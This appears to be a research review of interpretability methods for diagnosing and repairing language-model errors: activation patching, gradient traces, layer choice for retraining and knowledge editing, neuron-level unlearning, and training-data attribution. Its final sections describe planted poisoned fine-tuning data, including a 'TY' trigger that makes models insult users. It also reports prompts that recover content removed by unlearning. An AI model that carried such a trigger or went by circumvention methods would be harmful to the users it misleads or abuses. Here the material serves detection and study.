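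Layer 24 may have had the highest correction rate, and layer 20 the highest corruption rate, by chance. Averaged over all 28 layers, patching corrected 16.0 percent of false runs. If every layer had that success rate, at least one would still reach layer 24's 33.3 percent about 55 percent of the time. Chance could also explain layer 20's corruption rate of 87.5 percent, since the average was 68.5 percent. Patching layer 20 after the first token corrected 20.8, 29.2 and 12.5 percent of false runs in three parts of the study. The advantage over random patches also narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), even before adjusting for the choice of the best of 28 layers.

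The average gap between corruption and correction is too large to be luck, but it might arise because almost any disturbance of a correct run leads to a wrong answer, since only 10.4 percent of fresh samples were correct. The random patches don't rule this out because they were a control only for correction. Patching unrelated states into correct runs would test it.

Patching several tokens in a row worked better. At layer 20, corrections rose from 12.5 percent with one patched token to 33.3 percent with four. This fits the idea that the false answer already in the text keeps biasing the model toward the error, an effect that patching one token at one layer doesn't remove.

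### Is patching a fair standard?

All of these comparisons use patching as the measure of cause, but its results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that both choices can change which components look important.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One reference prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appears twice. With this prompt, a head that responds to repetition ranks second among the model's 144 attention heads. If the reference prompt only swaps the two names, a name still repeats, and the head drops out of the top 26.

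The direction of the patch matters as well. Let $Y(r, c)$ be the logit difference in favour of the right answer when the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$ and one component keeps its activation from prompt $c$. Restoring the component in a failing run has the effect $Y(\text{bad}, \text{good}) - Y(\text{bad}, \text{bad})$. Corrupting it in a successful run costs $Y(\text{good}, \text{good}) - Y(\text{good}, \text{bad})$. The two effects differ by

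$$Y(\text{good},\text{good}) - Y(\text{good},\text{bad}) - Y(\text{bad},\text{good}) + Y(\text{bad},\text{bad})$$

The difference between the effects of restoring and corrupting a component is an *interaction*, which is zero only if the component has the same effect whatever the rest of the model is doing. For one head in GPT-2, restoring it added 2.58 to the logit difference, while corrupting it took away only 0.29. When the two prompts differed by a single word, the rankings from restoring and corrupting had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, which are more common for real failures, the correlation fell as low as 0.10.

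A patch can also create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. If we take the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods create such combinations. Some are harmless, but others could produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

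Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by building hidden routes into four models. The routes stayed inactive on ordinary prompts but could become active under an intervention. How far a patched state was from natural ones poorly predicted which successful interventions had used a hidden route. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes showed signs of relying on unnatural activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30 percent on a grammar task for one method that searches for a direction to change. These numbers may be too low because the check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

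Later layers can compensate for a patch, as backup heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated 26 important heads in GPT-2 by giving them their activations from the reference prompt, which lowered the right answer's logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the right answer when the 26 are working but hurt it when the 26 are ablated. So a patch may restore a part that matters and still fail to fix the error, because other parts counteract it.

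Such interactions aren't always a problem. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, note that patching one component at a time generally can't show whether its effect would hold if another component changed. When they tested two connected heads in GPT-2, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6 percent of its typical size. But this result covers only one pair of heads in a small, well-studied model.

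### What this means for gradient traces

The sensitivity maps in these studies don't use gradients, so their disagreement with patching isn't direct evidence against a gradient trace. In the two-number example, the gradient of $\Delta$ is (1, 0). Multiplying it by each typo's change to the state gives 0 for the typo that moved the state by 10 and 1.2 for the one that produced "Florida". A trace of the logit difference can therefore give a low score to a change that is large when measured by distance.

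The trace may still be right if a patch fails at a high-scoring layer, because another layer may push the output in the same direction, as in the example with layers 10 and 20. Comparing a score with $\Delta$ helps, since a contribution of 1 can't reverse a lead of 1.5 by itself, but a contribution of 0.3 can reverse a lead of 0.2. This is only a rough guide in a real model, because later layers may respond to the change.

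Hu and colleagues tried a gradient on their reworded questions. They multiplied the gradient halfway through Qwen3-32B by the change in the hidden state there, to estimate how much of its lead the right answer would lose. The estimate predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.683, well below the 0.869 from the original lead alone, and it almost never predicted that the lead would disappear. They used only the final token position, so the test would miss any influence still at other token positions. Averaging gradients along the path to a patched state described the patch's effect better than a single gradient did, but a larger gap remained between the patch's effect and that of the whole rewording.

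None of these studies compares a contrastive trace with patching, layer by layer, on the same errors. Researchers could do this by taking failures with a clear error token and contrast token, then scoring every layer and position by relevance and by the size of the change from a matching successful prompt. They could then patch the highest-scoring positions from each list, and some random ones, singly and in pairs. If the patches chosen by relevance were effective more often than those chosen by size of change, that would be good evidence for using traces to choose where to intervene.

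## Does a trace show how to repair the error?

Masking a word of the prompt or skipping a layer can change one answer, but the model makes the same mistake the next time someone asks. A lasting repair has to change the weights, or the training data that produced them. Researchers have used gradients to choose which layers to retrain, which layer to edit and which neurons to suppress, and to attribute errors to training examples. To judge these choices, we need to compare them with random choices or those made by simpler methods.

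### Which layers to retrain

The most thorough comparison comes from image recognition. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, studied ResNet-18, a small network trained to sort the pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. It got 452 of 10,000 test images wrong. Pasichnyk computed the gradient norm of each of the network's seven layer groups on those images alone:

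| Layer group | Gradient norm on the errors |
|---|---|
| Block 3 | 10.56 |
| First convolution | 9.14 |
| Block 2 | 8.58 |
| Block 1 | 7.43 |
| Block 4 | 7.38 |
| First normalisation | 4.99 |
| Final classifier | 0.86 |

Pasichnyk then retrained the top three groups for 30 passes through the training data, keeping the rest of the network frozen. This corrected 55 errors and introduced 49 new ones, a net gain of six. In an earlier version of the paper, Pasichnyk took this as evidence that the gradients had found the right layers to repair.

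But retraining any three groups might have helped. Seven groups make only 35 possible triples, so Pasichnyk retrained all of them, starting each time from the same network with 453 errors:

| Rank | Groups retrained | Net errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution, first normalisation, block 3 | +18 |
| 2 | First normalisation, block 3, block 4 | +15 |
| 3 | First convolution, first normalisation, block 2 | +14 |
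| 11 | First convolution, block 2, block 3 (chosen by gradients) | +7 |
| 33 | First normalisation, block 1, block 4 | −13 |
| 34 | First normalisation, block 4, final classifier | −14 |
| 35 | Block 1, block 4, final classifier | −20 |

The choice based on gradients ranked 11th of 35. A random choice would rank at least that high 31 percent of the time, so Pasichnyk withdrew the claim.

The top of the ranking was somewhat informative. The 15 triples that included block 3, the top-ranked group, corrected 6.2 errors on average, while the 20 without it added 1.4 errors on average. But the second and third places in the ranking helped very little, since the chosen triple's gain of 7 is hardly more than the average for block 3 with two other groups picked at random.

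A small gradient norm may be a reason for caution, but it doesn't make a layer harmful to retrain in every combination. Pasichnyk also concludes that small norms reliably show which layers to leave alone, and the three groups with the smallest norms did come 34th when retrained together. However, a random triple would land in one of the last two places 6 percent of the time, and the second-best triple contains two of those three groups.

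These differences are small. The whole range, from +18 to −20, covers less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Two runs of the chosen triple gave +7 and +8, which suggests little noise, but another triple scored +22 in an earlier experiment and only +9 in the full comparison. If repeated runs often differ that much, the order of the 35 triples is uncertain.

ResNet-18 isn't a language model, and Pasichnyk proposed but did not run a similar test on models such as Llama-3-8B. The test would compute each layer's gradient norm on known failures and train adapters only in the layers with the largest norms. The adapter study in the previous section was similar, and the layers it picked partly by their weight gradients were the worst place for an adapter. Comparing every triple of layers would be much harder in a language model, because 32 layers make 4,960 triples. Testing each layer alone,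 plus about a hundred random triples, would still be a far better control than two or three random picks.

### Which layer to edit

Retraining changes a whole layer to fix many errors at once. *Knowledge editing* is meant to change the answer to one question and leave everything else alone. In ROME, a widely used method, the user supplies a question and a new answer, and the method makes a small, calculated change to one feed-forward matrix, in a layer that someone has to choose.

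An obvious choice is the layer where the model stores the old fact. Researchers have looked for this layer with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They add noise to the name in a question until the model can no longer answer, then restore the original activations in a few layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave evidence against this reasoning. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

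This result is partly due to how easy the edits were. On average, ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the remaining 41.5.

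### Layer Gradient Analysis

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, choose the layer with gradients instead. Their method, Layer Gradient Analysis, needs a set of questions with an old and a new answer for each. For every question and layer, it computes the gradient of the loss on the old answer and on the new one, both with respect to the layer's feed-forward weights $\theta_L$. It then takes the dot product of the two gradients and adds up the results over all the questions $q$:

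$$\phi_L = \sum_q \nabla_{\theta_L}\,\ell(q, \text{old}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_L}\,\ell(q, \text{new})$$

The layer with the highest total becomes the place to edit, after the method has excluded layers with extreme values.

This is close to the opposite of a contrastive trace. Suppose two layers have two weights each, and we want to change "Florida" to "Tallahassee":

| Layer | Gradient for "Florida" | Gradient for "Tallahassee" | Dot product | Length of the difference |
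|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| B | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −4 | 4.2 |

Layer Gradient Analysis chooses layer A, where the two answers have similar gradients. A small step in that layer that makes "Tallahassee" more likely therefore also makes "Florida" more likely, which seems odd for a repair. Layer B would have the larger norm in a contrastive trace of the weights, because the gradient of the logit difference is the difference between the two answers' gradients.

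Datta and colleagues justify the choice with a bound on the size of the edit. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ has length $\delta / \|g'\|$, where $g'$ is the gradient for the new answer. A high dot product guarantees that $g'$ isn't too small, so a small edit is enough. But this length depends only on $g'$, so the proof gives no reason why the old answer should matter. It does seem to matter in practice, since using $g'$ alone led to worse edits. One possible reason is that the two gradients point in similar directions in layers that process the question itself, whichever answer follows, but Datta and colleagues don't test this.

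On ZSRE, a set of factual questions, the researchers compared the method with the average of three random layers. The table shows how much of the new answer the edited model produced, and how many of its predictions on unrelated questions stayed the same:

| Model | New answer, random layers | New answer, chosen layer | Unrelated, random layers | Unrelated, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
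| Llama 2-7B | 95.8% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 82.0% | 95.4% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

The gains are large for two of the models, with slightly more damage to unrelated answers. The advantage over a layer chosen by causal tracing is much smaller. An overall score that averages several measures rose by about 2 percent on GPT-2 XL. But the gradient method takes much less computation than tracing, and was 30 to 60 times as fast as trying every layer.

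Many of these tests insert new or deliberately false facts. The WikiBio dataset is closer to repairing an error, because its edits correct what the model already says about a person. Editing the chosen layer of GPT-2 XL produced 74.8 percent of the corrected text, compared with 68.9 percent for the layer chosen by tracing. But the edits did a lot of damage with either layer, since only 56 percent of the predictions they should have left alone stayed the same.

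The best layer to edit also depends on the goal. For Gemma-3-12B on one dataset, layer 35 was best for producing the new answer, layer 40 for producing it when the question was reworded, and layer 0 for leaving other answers unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer was always best for leaving other answers unchanged, perhaps because editing it has little effect.

### Why both findings can hold

The 2023 result is compatible with a method like this because the two studies address different questions. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts how well an edit to that fact will work at a given layer. Datta and colleagues look for one layer that works well for a whole set of facts. The earlier study had also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, so there were differences between layers for such a method to predict.

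Choosing a separate layer for each fact adds little. When Datta and colleagues edited ZSRE facts in GPT-2 XL, they scored 100 percent using each fact's own best layer and 99.9 percent using the best single layer for all of them. They also found that choosing a layer from tracing results averaged over many facts works better than chance, even though a single fact's tracing result gives little information about where to edit that fact.

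We can sometimes repair an error by changing a layer that didn't cause it. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit difference between "Florida" and "Tallahassee", layer 20 adds nothing, and the contributions from the rest of the model cancel out. A trace correctly assigns the error to layer 5. We could change the weights of layer 5 so that it adds −1, or change layer 20 so that it subtracts 4. Either repair brings the total to −1, so the model would write "Tallahassee" just as reliably. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which an edit overrides information from other layers. The two repairs may affect answers to other questions differently, but that depends on what else each layer does, which a trace of this error doesn't measure.

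### Turning down neurons

Some repairs target individual neurons, the numbers inside a feed-forward sublayer after its nonlinear function. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find neurons behind false statements and then weakens them.

They first collect 512 prompts on which the model is uncertain or the available evidence is weak. For each generated token, a second model checks whether trusted documents support the text around it. The researchers also run the model eight times with some of its activations randomly switched off, to see whether it keeps giving the token a high probability. Tokens with little support and unstable probabilities get a high weight $h_t$. Each neuron $i$ in a layer then receives the score

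$$I_i = \sum_t h_t\, w_t\, |a_{t,i}\, g_{t,i}|$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that activation, and $w_t$ is larger when the layer's attention is concentrated on few tokens. This is gradient × input for a single neuron, without the sign.

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 for "Florida", its score is 1 (with both weights set to 1). A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.5 also scores 1, although switching it off would make "Florida" more likely. The next step can correct for this by training a gate on each of the top 1 percent of neurons in each layer. A gate can leave its neuron's activation unchanged or reduce it, down to zero. Training lowers the probability of the unsupported tokens, so a neuron that opposes "Florida" can keep its full activation. The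 training also includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts.

The score is less sensitive to confident errors because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. These errors therefore add little to a neuron's total, even though Zhang and colleagues consider them especially likely to reflect faulty memories.

The main tests measure how well the method removes information. On TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget invented authors, the researchers average a score for forgetting and a score for remaining useful. They also trained the same gates on neurons chosen in other ways:

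| Neurons chosen by | TOFU score | Change on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, same number in each layer | 0.728 | 0.0198 |
| Chance, with similar activations | 0.736 | 0.0186 |
| Chance, with similar gradients | 0.743 | 0.0179 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.759 | 0.0154 |
| The score above | 0.770 | 0.0138 |

The trace helps repair the error and reduces the side effects. But gates on random neurons came close to the best competing unlearning method, which scored 0.747. Much of the repair's success must therefore come from training the gates, whichever neurons they control.

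The chosen neurons also vary with the random seed. Two runs with different seeds shared about 60 percent of their chosen neurons. This suggests that the method is not finding the one place where a memory is stored, and the researchers accept that the same knowledge may exist elsewhere in the model.

The paper offers a patching test as evidence that the neurons matter. Restoring the original activations of the selected neurons brought back 62.8 percent of the unwanted behaviour, while restoring the same number of other neurons brought back 8.7 percent. But the edit changed only the selected neurons, so restoring them largely undoes it. The test confirms that the edit works through those neurons, but it doesn't show that they caused the behaviour in the original model.

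### Forgetting and correcting

On a test of hazardous knowledge, the edited model's accuracy fell from 52.6 to 24.4 percent, about the same as guessing, while its score on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, fell by only 0.9 points. Editing the model to forget a set of law questions had a larger side effect, lowering its accuracy on questions it should still have answered from 71.3 to 48.9 percent. Accuracy on such questions rose in similar tests on physics and economics.

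Accuracy on the law questions the model was meant to forget fell to 15.3 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The model may have stopped giving valid answers, or it may have avoided the right option, which would mean it still had some information about which one was right. Other tests suggest that the information was partly hidden. Prompts designed to get around the edit recovered 38.4 percent of the content it was meant to remove, and rewording the questions recovered 27.8 percent.

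These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can forget things it knows correctly, which is different from repairing an error. A more relevant measure is the share of the model's output that trusted documents don't support, which fell from 27.1 to 11.8 percent according to a checking model that wasn't used to select the neurons. The drop is substantial, but a model can also reduce unsupported statements by saying less.

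The training objective lowers the probability of the false words but has nothing that favours the true ones. For the Tampa question, the gates could make "Florida" less likely without making "Tallahassee" the answer. Making the false answer less likely may be enough if the right one was already a close second. If the model never learned the right answer, weakening neurons can't supply it. Zhang and colleagues recommend correcting the model or giving it better evidence in such cases.

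### Tracing an error to training examples

If a few bad training examples taught the model its mistake, a more direct repair would be to remove or correct them and retrain the model. Earlier methods look for such examples by comparing weight gradients, which have one number per trainable weight. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead compare hidden states and their gradients, a method they call Representation Gradient Tracing.

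The method first chooses a layer by measuring, on a small set of examples, how similar the hidden states of neighbouring layers are. It picks the point where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum. This resembles the disagreement measures used to find unstable layers, but the chosen layer only has to be a good place to compare examples and needn't have caused the error. Almost any layer worked for finding harmful training examples.

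Each training example, and each failure, then gets a *signature* made of two vectors joined end to end:

$$s = \big[\,h_{\text{last}},\; g_{\text{first}}\,\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the question. $g_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, and it indicates how that state should change to make the response more likely. The method ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and the failure's.

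A second score identifies the responsible words within a training example. The method scales the gradient at each token of the failed response to length 1, adds up these vectors, and takes the dot product of the sum with the gradient at each token of the training example. If the sum is (1, 0) and the gradients at "nearly", "pure" and "Na" in a training example are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), their scores are 0, 0.6 and 1. All of this takes only one backward pass per example.

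To know which examples were really responsible, Li and colleagues planted them. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with one of four kinds of bad data: answers to harmful requests, insults in response to any prompt starting with "TY", answers that replaced silver with "Na" (the symbol for sodium), and answers that replaced Canada with Korea. They then took failures from each model and counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked training examples were planted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

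| Planted data | Share of training set | Best earlier method | Representation Gradient Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 45.3% | 100% |
| "TY" trigger | 5% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Silver replaced by "Na" | 10% | 44.6% | 98.0% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 10% | 37.9% | 88.2% |

On the trigger task, the earlier methods did no better than picking examples at random. In one case with the silver data, the model answered "Na" when asked for the element with atomic number 47. The word scores highlighted "Na" in training examples about Roman coins and about metals that can be drawn into wire.

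### Do planted errors resemble ordinary ones?

Planted examples resemble each other and the failures they cause. Every trigger example starts with "TY", and every silver example is about silver and contains "Na". A text search could find most of them. Li and colleagues compared their method with six other gradient-based methods, so we don't know whether it does better than searching for training examples with similar wording or similar hidden states.

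The signature may work partly in this way. In the silver example, the failed response is a full sentence ending in "Na", but the signature takes its gradient from the first word. That gradient can still carry information about later words, because attention passes information forward. But the other half of the signature summarizes the prompt, so it would be similar for any two questions about silver, whether the training answer was right or wrong. A harder test would mix in an equal number of correct answers about silver and check whether the method still ranked the wrong ones first.

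The planted data caused the failures. The silver and Canada mistakes never appeared in models trained only on clean data, but appeared on 78 to 87 percent of test questions after training on the planted examples. This comparison tests the hundred examples together, so it doesn't show that the ten highest-ranked ones mattered more than the rest. Deleting only those ten would probably leave the error in place, since the model would still learn it from the other 90.

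Ordinary errors often don't come from such a set of bad examples. If a model answers "Florida" to the question about Tampa, one possible cause is the huge number of texts that contain "Tampa, Florida". Those texts are all correct, and deleting them would make the model worse. Another possible cause is that the training data rarely mention Tallahassee. The repair would then be to add examples, and ranking the existing ones can't identify what is missing. The lean towards common words that Ruscio and Thompson found in many factual errors is also unlikely to come from a small set of documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested biases built up from countless examples, or the trillions of tokens used in a model's initial training.

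The planted data are more realistic as a model of fine-tuning. A company might train a model on a few thousand of its own documents, some with an outdated price or a wrong product name, and then see the model repeat the mistake. To test whether the trace helps, one would correct the examples it ranks highest, fine-tune again and count how often the mistake returns, then do the same with an equal number of examples found by an ordinary text search.
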